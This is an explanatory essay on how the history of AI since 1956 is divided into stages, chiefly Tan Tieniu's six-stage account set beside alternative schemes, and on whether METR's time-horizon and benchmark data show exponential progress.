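# The stages of artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and whether progress is now exponential

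## What counts as a stage, and what exponential growth means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. The name dates from 1955. Since then the field has had booms and slumps, and people who write its history usually divide it into stages. One common version runs from an initial period through periods of reflection, applications, downturn and steady development to a boom that began around 2011. Many commentators call that boom exponential. How the field's history divides into stages, and whether its growth counts as exponential, both depend heavily on what one chooses to measure.

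A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a picture, and produces an output, such as an answer or a label. For most present-day AI, programmers build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, but do not write the rules for turning inputs into outputs. Instead, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, when the output is wrong. This process is called training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a leading model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they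 want and penalise the others.

Compute is short for computational resources. Bengio and colleagues use the term for chips, software and data centres together, but people who plot its growth usually mean the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). Training a model and running it both take compute, and recent models have improved partly because they calculate for longer before each answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now.

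### What marks a stage

Dividing the history of AI into stages requires a rule for where each stage starts and ends. The rule could be based on the method most researchers use, how much money governments and companies put in, what people expect of AI, which products people buy and use, or how well machines score on tests. These have not all changed at the same times, so they give different dates.

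Many popular accounts place an AI winter, a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI research, between 1974 and 1980. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), a column in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, the historian Thomas Haigh checks this against the membership of SIGART, the society's AI interest group. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. That growth is hard to reconcile with a general decline in the field, though it does not prove that the research was going well, since joining a society takes little effort and membership measures interest rather than results. Haigh allows that a few prominent laboratories may have suffered in those years, and their members were the people most likely to write memoirs. He also points out that insiders have built the story of AI around shifts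 in government funding, whereas scientists who write about the history of their own fields mostly focus on ideas and techniques. That habit partly explains why the usual dates match changes in funding.

Whether the years after the 1980s boom count as a slump depends on the measure. Haigh calls them "a two-decade slump" in a later column for Communications of the ACM, and some indicators support him. In *Between the Booms* (2024) he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Yet Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning, which gave the field a new foundation, came out in 1988. From 1996 commercial machines used neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and by the end of the decade people could dictate to a home computer. Anyone who dated stages by method or application would count these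 years as productive.

Even the term "artificial intelligence" has been applied inconsistently. Haigh notes that ARPA, the American military research agency, classed its speech-recognition programme of the 1970s as AI, while IBM did not think of its own work on the same problem that way. The length of a list of AI applications from that decade therefore depends on whose labels the compiler accepts.

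Measured ability seems the natural criterion for how fast AI is improving, and it can help show the shape of progress in the present boom, but it is hardly any help with earlier stages. Comparing those stages would require a test that researchers can give to machines from different decades, and the tests in use today go back only a few years. One of the longest-running series, from the research organisation METR, begins with models from 2019.

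### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time, and one can write it as

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

where x0 is the starting value, t the time elapsed and T the doubling time. After one doubling time the quantity is 2·x0, after two it is 4·x0, and so on. Nothing in the formula requires the growth to be quick. A savings account at 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double.

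Growth can also be faster than exponential. In the hyperbolic case the doublings themselves come closer and closer together, according to

x(t) = x0 · c/(c − t)

where c is a fixed date. With c at 16 months, the quantity doubles in the first 8 months, again in the next 4, again in the next 2, and it passes every finite value before month 16. No real quantity can do this for long, so a hyperbolic curve can only describe a stretch of history. Forecasters take it seriously for AI because models that help with AI research might shorten each doubling in turn.

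Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling L:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets the steepness and m is the date of the inflection point, where the quantity has reached half the ceiling and the increase per unit of time is greatest. The curve is almost exponential well before m and almost flat well after it. All the quantities in the table below start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles every period, and the logistic one, which has a ceiling of 100, grows at nearly the same rate as the exponential one at first.

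| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

After two periods, nobody with slightly noisy measurements could tell the exponential from the logistic. After eight, nobody could confuse them.

### Doubling times and yearly factors

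People quote exponential growth either as a doubling time or as a factor per year. If the doubling time is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/T).

The doubling times cited most often in arguments about AI are METR's. They track a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete in about half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, and at 108.9 days, or 3.6 months, since 2024 on its older set of tasks. A seven-month doubling time means 12/7 = 1.71 doublings a year, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, each year. A 3.6-month doubling time means 3.33 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 10.

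Because T is in the exponent, small changes to it have large effects. METR found a doubling time since 2024 of 88.6 days on its newer set of tasks. That is only 20 days shorter, but it raises the yearly factor from about 10 to about 17. Rounding 196 days, which is about six and a half months, up to seven months lowers the yearly factor from 3.6 to 3.3. Over six years, this rounding reduces the total growth from roughly 2,300-fold to roughly 1,250-fold.

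### How the scale can decide the answer

Take the logarithm to base 2 of both sides of the exponential formula and it becomes

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/T

which is a straight line. If the length of task that models can complete doubles regularly, the number of doublings goes up by the same amount every year. One history is then exponential in minutes and linear in doublings.

The choice of axis greatly changes how the same growth looks. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. On a linear axis, the last doubling, from 160 to 320 minutes, takes up half the chart's height, and the early models all appear close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same height, and the last is one of about six and a half.

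Both axes are valid. Earthquake magnitude rises in equal steps from 5 to 6 to 7, while the energy released multiplies by about 32 at each step. Seismologists can convert between the two because energy has an agreed unit. There is no such unit for AI ability. Human working time has a unit and a true zero, which is an advantage over most test scores, but it is unclear whether a model that can manage four-hour tasks is twice as able as one that can manage two-hour tasks, or only slightly better. If difficulty rises slowly with task length, doubling the length is a modest gain in ability, and hours could grow exponentially while ability grows linearly. More measurements of task length would not settle this, because both readings fit the same data. A claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is growing.

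### Scores with a ceiling

Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which cannot keep doubling for long because it cannot exceed 100%. A score of 10% can double only three times, to 80%, and a score of 1% only six times, to 64%.

The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* applies this to four charts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, had published to support calling AI progress "exponential". One shows GDPval, a test that compares AI output with the work of human experts. Mollick's fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would pass 100% about seven weeks later. The post points out that by the summer the curve would have AI beating the experts 110% of the time, which is impossible. On the chart for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the exponential curve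 had already reached 100%, where it abruptly went flat. Actual scores ran from about 12% to about 94%, and the curve overestimated each of the latest eight models.

The post is clearly right about the scores, and it adds that Mollick had once conceded in passing that "technically" he meant a logistic improvement. Its conclusion that the charts are evidence of slowing improvement in AI is weaker, because a curve that levels off near 100% looks the same whether ability has reached a limit or the test can't measure further improvement. A pupil who gets 98% on a long division test may be learning mathematics faster than ever, but the test has no questions left that could detect it.

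The choice of scale matters here too. If the logistic column of the table is read as a percentage score, the odds of a right answer against a wrong one start at 1 to 99, rise to 4 to 99 after two periods and reach 16 to 99 after four. The odds double every period and have no ceiling. The same results are therefore logistic as a percentage, exponential as odds, and a straight line as the logarithm of the odds.

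### Fast, exponential, and exponential for how long

The claims that AI progress is fast, that it is exponential, and that it will stay exponential need different evidence, but arguments about AI often treat them as one claim.

Two measurements, one earlier and one later, are enough to show that progress is fast. The GPQA Diamond scores show this whatever curve one draws through them. Showing that progress is exponential requires repeated measurements of a named quantity, growth by a roughly constant factor between them, and a check that other curves fit worse. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a check for time horizons. An exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR decided against a logistic curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because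 a logistic curve fitted only to the early part of the growth can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

Simple arithmetic supports that last worry. Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same initial doubling time, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three of those doubling times, they reach 7.5 and 7.9. That gap is about 6%, whereas the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. Data this imprecise can support the claim that growth has been exponential so far while giving almost no information about where it will stop.

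A forecast that growth will stay exponential therefore has to draw on something besides the curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that people who have no idea why a trend exists use the time since it last changed shape as their median guess for how much longer it will continue. This is because someone who comes upon a trend at a random moment is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. By the same logic, the trend has a one-in-four chance of continuing for at least three times as long as it has already run, and a one-in-four chance of ending within a third of the time it has already run.

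For AI, the rule's answer depends on whether the time-horizon trend has changed shape. If it has kept one shape since 2019, it is about seven years old, and there are even odds that it lasts into the 2030s. If the faster doubling since 2024 counts as a change of shape, the current trend is less than three years old, and the even-odds date for its end falls before the end of the decade. But the rule is meant for trends that nobody understands, and this one is partly understood. Some of the growth has come from developers using more compute, and according to the same essay, forecasters who study the causes expect that scaling can continue at its present rate for another few years, mainly by building more data centres.

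## The six-stage account, from 1956 to the boom that began in 2011

Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist, divided the history of AI into six stages, from an initial period to a boom. He was deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2018, when he presented the stages in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles most of the Chinese legislature's work between its annual sessions. An English translation appeared under the title *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan told the legislators that scholars describe the field's history in different ways and that the six stages were his own division.

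| Stage | Dates | What Tan cites |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | 1956 to early 1960s | Theorem proving, a checkers program, the LISP language |
| Reassessment | 1960s to early 1970s | A failed proof about continuous functions, laughable machine translation |
| Application | Early 1970s to mid-1980s | Expert systems in medicine, chemistry and geology |
| Downturn | Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | The limits of expert systems |
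| Steady development | Mid-1990s to 2010 | The internet, Deep Blue, IBM's "Smarter Planet" |
| Boom | 2011 onward | Deep neural networks, big data, graphics processors |

English versions use different names for the same stages. The Chinese names appear on Tianyi Cloud's *人工智能发展历程* ("The course of AI's development"), a web page that reproduces Tan's text, including the phrase "we divide". The first stage there is 起步发展期, a period of getting started, and the second is 反思发展期, a period of reflection. "Initial" and "reflective" are therefore other names for the stages the table calls early development and reassessment, and the "low" period in some versions is the table's downturn. The first three Chinese names all contain the word for development, although Tan describes the second stage as one failure after another.

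### Proofs, checkers and LISP

Tan's first stage opens with the workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, as do most histories, including Aalto University's course page *Milestones and AI Cycles*. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had proposed the meeting to find out whether machines could simulate human intelligence. The workshop gave the field its name and brought together people who later founded its laboratories, though it solved no major problem.

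Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had already built one program, the Logic Theorist, to prove theorems in symbolic logic. It started from the theorem and searched backwards for something already known to be true. *人工智能故事书* (2026) ("The AI storybook"), a popular Chinese primer, compares this method to a child making a sandwich from a picture of the finished one. The child works out which parts the sandwich needs, looks for them in the kitchen, and tries another way if one is missing.

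A short proof shows the method. Suppose the goal is

(p → ¬p) → ¬p

which means that a statement that implies its own negation is false. The program has an axiom, (a ∨ a) → a, or "if a or a, then a". Putting ¬p in place of a gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. In this system x → y is shorthand for ¬x ∨ y, so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, and the line turns into the goal. When no axiom matched so neatly, the program looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the goal" and tried to prove A instead. If that led nowhere, it went back and tried a different A.

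The checkers program that Tan mentions was Arthur Samuel's, and it improved with practice. It scored a position by adding up weighted features:

V = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + … + wn·fn

Each f is a measurable feature of the board, such as the program's own pieces minus the opponent's, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. According to *人工智能故事书*, there were thirty-odd features. During a game the program compared its quick score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. If the quick score was 3 and looking ahead gave 5, the quick score was too low, so the program raised the weights of the features that counted in the position's favour. It could make these corrections without being told which move was a mistake. The neural networks of the sixth stage learn in a similar way, but they have millions or billions of weights and mostly learn the features as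 well.

McCarthy designed LISP in 1958, and researchers came to hand-code much of this work in it. LISP handled lists of symbols, such as the parts of a sentence or the steps of a proof, whereas most languages of the time handled numbers. Since a LISP program was itself a list, one program could build or alter another.

Tan calls this the field's first high-water mark. But logic and checkers suit computers unusually well, because the rules are complete, every position has an exact description, and a program can check whether it has won. Researchers then moved on to problems without those advantages.

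### Harder problems and two critical reports

Tan gives two examples of the second stage's failures. The first is that machines could not prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous, a first-year mathematics exercise. The proof takes a few lines. It keeps f and g each within a distance ε/2 of their values, so f + g stays within ε of its value. A person quickly sees that halving the distance will work. But the theorem doesn't mention halves, and a program that derives whatever it can from its axioms produces a huge number of irrelevant lines before a useful one.

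This is an example of combinatorial explosion. With ten possible steps at each point, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10 billion sequences of ten. A method that works on short problems can therefore fail on slightly longer ones, and a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

The second example is machine translation, which had begun with a success. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. According to *人工智能导论* ("Introduction to artificial intelligence"), a 2025 textbook from Huaqiao University by Gou Jin and Ying Hui, some CIA officials expected American embassies in the Soviet bloc to manage soon without local staff. But the demonstration had avoided the main difficulty, which is that common words have several meanings,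 and choosing the right one takes knowledge of the subject that grammar rules don't contain.

The usual illustration is "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak," which was supposedly machine-translated from English into Russian and back, and returned as a remark about good vodka and spoiled meat. *人工智能故事书* retells it as a classic case from the research of the time. The story is probably a joke, since nobody has produced a record of a machine doing this, but programs did make this kind of mistake. "Spirit" can mean a drink, and a program that looks up words one by one has no basis for choosing the other meaning.

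In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of experts under the US National Research Council, reported that human translators were cheaper and more accurate than machines. American funding for machine translation then fell sharply. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found few practical results and named the combinatorial explosion as a main reason. According to Gou and Ying, he also recommended cutting funding.

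The reports were narrower than later retellings suggest. ALPAC reviewed machine translation, not theorem proving or robots. Lighthill wrote seven years later for a British funding body, after Tan's next stage had begun. Tan mentions neither report in his account of these years and instead blames researchers' unrealistic targets.

There is good evidence that researchers set such targets. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

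Some of the best-known programs of the period also date from this supposed trough. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd began in the late 1960s, let a user type English instructions to move toy blocks in a simulated world. It could work out that "it" in "take it off" meant the red pyramid from the previous sentence. When told to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. It could do this because it already held a description of every object and a short list of things that could happen to each.

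*人工智能故事书* describes an invented student who tries to extend the approach by building a virtual café. A block is either red or not red, but a mug can be full, empty, hot or cold, and it also has to be clean enough to use, which the student cannot express as a rule. After about a hundred rules, the program can make one black coffee. The approach was sound for a world that somebody could describe completely, and in the 1970s researchers looked for parts of the real world that could be described almost as fully.

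### Expert systems

An expert system was a program that stored what a human expert knew about one narrow subject, mostly as if-then rules, and applied it to particular cases. Tan describes expert systems as a move from general reasoning to specialised knowledge, and names medicine, chemistry and geology as the fields where they succeeded.

The two main parts of an expert system were the knowledge base, which held the rules, and the inference engine, a general program that matched those rules against the facts of a case and selected the next question. Because the two were separate, a doctor could in principle correct a rule without changing the rest of the program, and a team could use the same engine for another subject.

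*人工智能故事书* works through an invented diagnosis. The patient reports a blocked nose, and the engine finds three rules that mention it:

1. If it has lasted less than 10 days, with a runny nose or a cough and no high fever, the illness is probably a common cold.
2. If it has lasted less than 10 days, with aches all over and a sudden high fever, the illness is probably flu.
3. If it has lasted more than 10 days, with itchy eyes and symptoms that change with the season, the illness is probably a pollen allergy.

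To separate them, the engine checks whether the patient has had a sudden fever above 38.5°C. The patient answers no, which counts against rule 2. The engine then checks when the symptoms began. The patient answers three days ago, which fits rule 1 but not rule 3. Finally, the patient reports a cough but no muscle pain, so every condition of rule 1 holds and the system reports a cold. It can now use that conclusion as a fact in other rules, such as one that suggests a medicine for colds.

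Real evidence is rarely so clear, and MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s for diagnosing bacterial infections, attached a number to each conclusion. One of its rules held that if a bacterium had a certain reaction to a stain, was round and grew in chains, there was evidence of strength 0.7 that it was a streptococcus. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, the system combined them as

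a + b·(1 − a)

so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. More evidence raised confidence without ever taking it past 1. In a blind comparison MYCIN's treatment advice did about as well as that of specialists, though hospitals never adopted it for routine use.

XCON, which Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker DEC, went into daily use. DEC's customers could choose among hundreds of components, and staff sometimes put together orders with incompatible parts. According to *人工智能故事书*, XCON reportedly cut the error rate from as much as 35% to 2% and saved the company between $25 million and $40 million a year. This is better evidence of usefulness than exists for most of the earlier programs, because the work was real and mistakes cost money. It was also a favourable case, because DEC had designed the components itself and somebody there knew, or could find out,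 which ones fitted together.

### Why expert systems disappointed

Tan explains the downturn in his account by listing faults that appeared as companies used expert systems more widely, rather than by naming an event. The systems covered narrow fields, lacked common sense, reasoned too simply, and did not work well across several machines or with existing databases. The knowledge in them was also hard to acquire.

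Acquiring knowledge was probably the most expensive problem. Somebody had to interview an expert and turn the answers into rules, and experts often cannot explain how they recognise a case. The work continued after the system went into service. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and DEC had to keep rewriting them as it changed its products. Any new rule could conflict with an old one that its author had never seen. The effect of a change became harder to predict as a system grew, so maintenance costs rose as the system became more useful.

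Lack of common sense limited what a system could do outside the cases its builders had foreseen. The café in *人工智能故事书* provides another example, in which a customer asks for ice and a waiter brings it in a glass. A program with only the instruction to follow might throw a handful of ice towards the table. A programmer can add a rule about containers, but ordinary life needs an enormous number of such rules, and people rarely notice them until someone breaks one.

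The hardware business failed for a different reason. During the boom, companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, expensive computers with processors designed to run LISP programs quickly. By 1987 general-purpose workstations could run the same software nearly as well for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Companies that had invested in them lost heavily, but the collapse is weak evidence about whether expert systems worked. Some expert systems were moved to cheaper computers, and rule-based programs stayed in use in banking, insurance and manufacturing, often under other names.

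Japan invested more heavily in the same kind of reasoning. In 1982 its government launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers designed for logical inference and able to handle ordinary language. The project produced working prototypes but fell well short of its original aims, and it ended in 1992. Gou and Ying put the cost at 50 billion yen and describe the project as a national gamble that shook confidence in AI around the world. They also blame it for the collapse of Japan's whole computer industry, which is hard to believe, because Japanese firms faced many larger pressures.

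Gou and Ying date the start of AI's second slump to the mid-1990s because they treat the Japanese failure as the turning point. Tan has the slump ending in the mid-1990s, followed by steady development. *人工智能故事书* dates its start to the end of the 1980s, based on the collapse of the hardware market. These three Chinese accounts disagree by up to a decade about when the slump began.

### Deep Blue and learning from statistics

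Tan credits the recovery to the internet, which made far more data available and gave AI new uses. But his two landmark events for 1995 to 2010 both come from IBM and have little to do with that explanation. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. In 2008 IBM announced "Smarter Planet", a corporate campaign for putting sensors and data analysis into systems such as power grids and traffic networks.

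Deep Blue used specially designed chips to examine around 200 million positions a second, and scored them with a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned. This was closer to Samuel's method of looking ahead than to anything involving web data. It was less ambitious than Samuel's program in one respect, because his program learned much more of its scoring from play. The match was a landmark for the public, but it mattered less to researchers than the shift they had begun from writing rules by hand to making estimates from examples.

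To filter junk email, for example, an expert system would use rules that someone had written for recognising junk, while a statistical filter counts words in messages that people have already sorted. Suppose that "prize" appears in 20% of junk messages and 1% of genuine ones, and "meeting" in 1% of junk and 10% of genuine ones. If a new message is equally likely to be junk or genuine before the filter reads it, the word "prize" makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of junk. If the message also contains "meeting", the filter multiplies the odds by 1/10, which lowers them to 2 to 1. This calculation treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but the filters worked well anyway. When the senders of junk change their vocabulary, new counts replace the old ones, and no expert has to revise a rule.

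Translation changed in the same way. In the early 1990s, IBM researchers used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, published in English and French, to estimate how likely a word or phrase in one language was to correspond to one in the other. Such a system can learn that "spirit" usually has one translation near "willing" and another near "bottle", without containing a definition of either sense. Machine translation, which ALPAC had judged a distant prospect, became practical once there was enough text and computers were fast enough to process it. The amount of data mattered as it never had for the Logic Theorist, and this is the strongest support for Tan's claim that the internet made the difference.

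### Neural networks on graphics processors

Tan dates the boom from 2011 and attributes it to large collections of data, cloud computing, sensors, graphics processors and deep neural networks arriving together. A deep network has many layers of units, each working on the output of the layer before. In a network for recognising pictures, the first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to shapes and whole objects.

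The result that convinced most specialists came in 2012, a year after Tan's starting date. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a deep network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and entered it in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

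Their network used an improved version of a design from the 1980s and ran on two graphics cards of a kind made for video games. These cards suited the job because most of the work in a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Many of those multiplications are independent, so a graphics processor can do thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Training took less than a week. A network that large would have been hard to train at all on the computers of a decade earlier.

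Tan's examples from the following years include speech recognition with an error rate of 5.1%, about the same as a professional stenographer's, and systems that diagnosed skin cancer as well as doctors did. In 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol four games to one. Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach, so AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, which made its search through possible continuations manageable.

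By 2016, American federal spending on unclassified AI research had reached an estimated $1.2 billion a year, according to *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research*, and China issued a national AI plan in 2017. Tan cautioned that the breakthroughs were in specialised systems, each good at one kind of task, and that general AI was still at its starting point.

Tan ended his account of the six stages by saying that AI had entered "a new surge of explosive growth". His evidence is a set of events and applications chosen after the fact. He tracks no quantity across the stages, so his account gives no doubling time. Elsewhere in the lecture he does say that investment in AI reached $15.2 billion in 2017, up 141% on the year before, which implies about $6.3 billion in 2016. Two years of figures cannot show whether that growth was exponential, and investment reflects people's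 hopes for AI. "Explosive" fairly describes the mood and activity of 2018, but Tan did not show that growth was exponential.

### The lessons Tan drew

Tan drew six lessons from this history for the legislators. AI advances when theory, data, computing power and practical uses are all in place. It depends on basic research, on demand from users and on exchange between disciplines. Those who fund it should tolerate failure. Finally, planners should set aims in stages that suit the science of their time, because several downturns, he said, "were the result of unrealistic development goals". Gou and Ying draw a similar lesson from the first low, and tell researchers to set realistic goals and avoid exaggerated publicity.

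The explanation fits the 1960s well. Researchers promised translation and general intelligence within years, sponsors paid for the work, and neither arrived. It fits the 1980s less well. The Fifth Generation project had unrealistic goals, but XCON met its modest ones, and Lisp machines failed because cheaper computers caught up. Tan's own list for that decade consists almost entirely of technical faults. Companies might have suffered less from those faults if they had expected less of the technology, but by that reasoning almost any disappointment counts as an unrealistic goal.

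There is also some tension with his lesson about basic research. His example is Hinton, who worked on neural networks for thirty years before they succeeded. In 1988, thirty years before the lecture, the field was in the middle of the downturn Tan describes, and many researchers thought neural networks had little future. A planner who funded only goals that looked realistic at the time would probably have turned Hinton down. Tan's call to tolerate failure partly answers this, but it gives a funder no way to distinguish Hinton's long-term research from Japan's. Both looked ahead of their time in 1988, and they differed in whether the data and computing power they lacked would eventually help.

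### How Chinese teaching materials have extended the scheme

Tan spoke four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models widely known. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text so that they can process and generate it. Tan's sixth stage has no end date, so later writers have had to decide whether the new models belong in it.

In a public lecture of February 2026, *大模型概念、技术与应用实践* ("Large models: concepts, technology and applications"), Lin Ziyu of Xiamen University also divides AI since 1956 into six stages. He then sets out five further stages for its future and places ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 beside them. Such a scheme suits his audience. His notes for teachers on the first chapter of his general textbook, *第1章 人工智能概述 备课方法* (2026) ("Chapter 1, overview of AI: preparing the lesson"), are for a course open to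 students of every faculty, including complete beginners, and advise against formulas and technical detail.

Gou and Ying count three peaks and two troughs. Their third peak starts after 2010 and includes AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so they treat large language models as a continuation of the boom that Tan described. Their details are not always reliable. They date the start of the ChatGPT series to 2018 and "ChatGPT 3" to 2020, but those are the dates of the underlying models GPT-1 and GPT-3; ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They also disclose that an AI system searched the web and wrote their list of milestones for 1956 to 1970. Claude Fable 5.1, an AI model, wrote the main text of the Shanghai Jiao Tong University course book *Hello, AI* (2026), and the professor who teaches the course checked it. Models that learned the history of AI from existing accounts are now helping to write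 new ones, so familiar dates can easily spread without anyone checking them against the original records.

A set of training slides from Peking University, *走进人工智能2.0* (2025) ("Entering AI 2.0"), departs most clearly from the six stages. Xiao Rui divides the history into four eras by how machines acquire their abilities: rules and knowledge until 1996, data and learning until 2006, neural networks and deep learning until 2020, and large models since then. His first era covers four of Tan's stages, because the successes of the 1970s and the disappointments of the 1980s came from the same method.

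Large language models fit the sixth stage well on technical grounds. They are deep neural networks that learn in the same basic way as the ImageNet winner of 2012 and run on descendants of the graphics processors it used. The argument for a new stage is their range of abilities. Tan distinguished specialised systems, where he saw the breakthroughs, from general ones, which he thought had barely begun. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine, so by his distinction the years since 2020 could reasonably count as a seventh stage.

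## Other ways of dividing the history, and what the historical record supports

There are several well-known alternatives to Tan's six stages, each based on a different criterion. Popular accounts in English usually describe two AI winters with booms on either side. Kautz (2021), then a division director at the US National Science Foundation, counts the booms, or summers, instead in *The Third AI Summer*. DARPA (2018), the military research agency formerly called ARPA, sorts AI into three waves of technology. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, uses overlapping periods, which are listed in a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore.

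| Scheme | Periods | What marks a period |
|---|---|---|
| Two winters | Winters in about 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 | Funding and interest |
| Kautz | A summer in 1948–1966 and a winter in 1967–1977, with two more summers since | Enthusiasm, funding and approach |
| DARPA | Handcrafted knowledge from the 1960s, statistical learning from the 1990s, then contextual adaptation | Technique and the abilities it gives a machine |
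| Russell and Norvig | 1952–69, 1966–73, 1969–79, then periods starting in 1980, 1986, 1987 and 1995 | Ideas and research practice |

Even the schemes that divide the history into seasons give different dates. Kautz's first winter begins seven years before the usual one and ends three years earlier, so the two overlap only from 1974 to 1977. He tracks enthusiasm, funding and approaches together, but these can easily diverge, since researchers often change their approach when the money runs out.

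DARPA's scheme has no winters. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as the agency's director, Prabhakar rates AI on perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning, and describes the first wave as "still advancing". Tax software, for example, still reasons through thousands of handwritten rules, though it doesn't learn from the returns it processes. DARPA also used the 2018 version of the scheme to announce more than $2 billion of spending on the third wave, in which machines would adapt to new situations and explain their results.

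It is unclear whether that third wave has arrived. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still places the field in the second wave because today's models learn statistical associations from huge amounts of data. But a language model can take on an unfamiliar task from a written instruction, which looks a lot like adapting to context. Language models have therefore at least begun to show third-wave abilities using second-wave techniques, although DARPA's planners had expected a new ability to need a new technique.

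Russell and Norvig let their periods overlap, so they don't have to choose one label for each year. By their dates, researchers in 1972 were discovering that many of their problems were too complex to compute, and were also building the first knowledge-based systems. Neural networks return to popularity in 1986 and AI "becomes a science" in 1987, just as the second winter starts in the two-winter account. But such a list doesn't show whether a given year was good or bad for the field.

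### The late 1970s

In the two-winter account, the middle and late 1970s are the lowest point of the first winter. Tan places the same years in his application stage, when expert systems were on the rise. The two accounts can't both be right about the whole field.

The evidence for an AI winter starts with British research grants. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's own papers to show that the Science Research Council steered his supposedly independent review. Haigh argues further, in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and was paid £12.60 a day. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots.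 He saw value in the first two but very little in the bridge.

Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), the document people most often blame for the AI winter, attacked one kind of AI research. As the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes, Lighthill thought work on factory automation had produced tangible gains. He also praised SHRDLU, the program that moved toy blocks, though he added that "one swallow does not make a summer". He begins his report by noting that the council was receiving more and more applications for funding.

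Accounts differ on what happened next at Edinburgh. In 1982 Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that it had been short of both. Lighthill replied that his report had greatly helped AI there to flourish, according to the letters Agar cites. He was defending his own work, so his view should carry somewhat less weight. Yearly totals of British AI grants would be much better evidence than either opinion, but Haigh's case against the winter does not include any.

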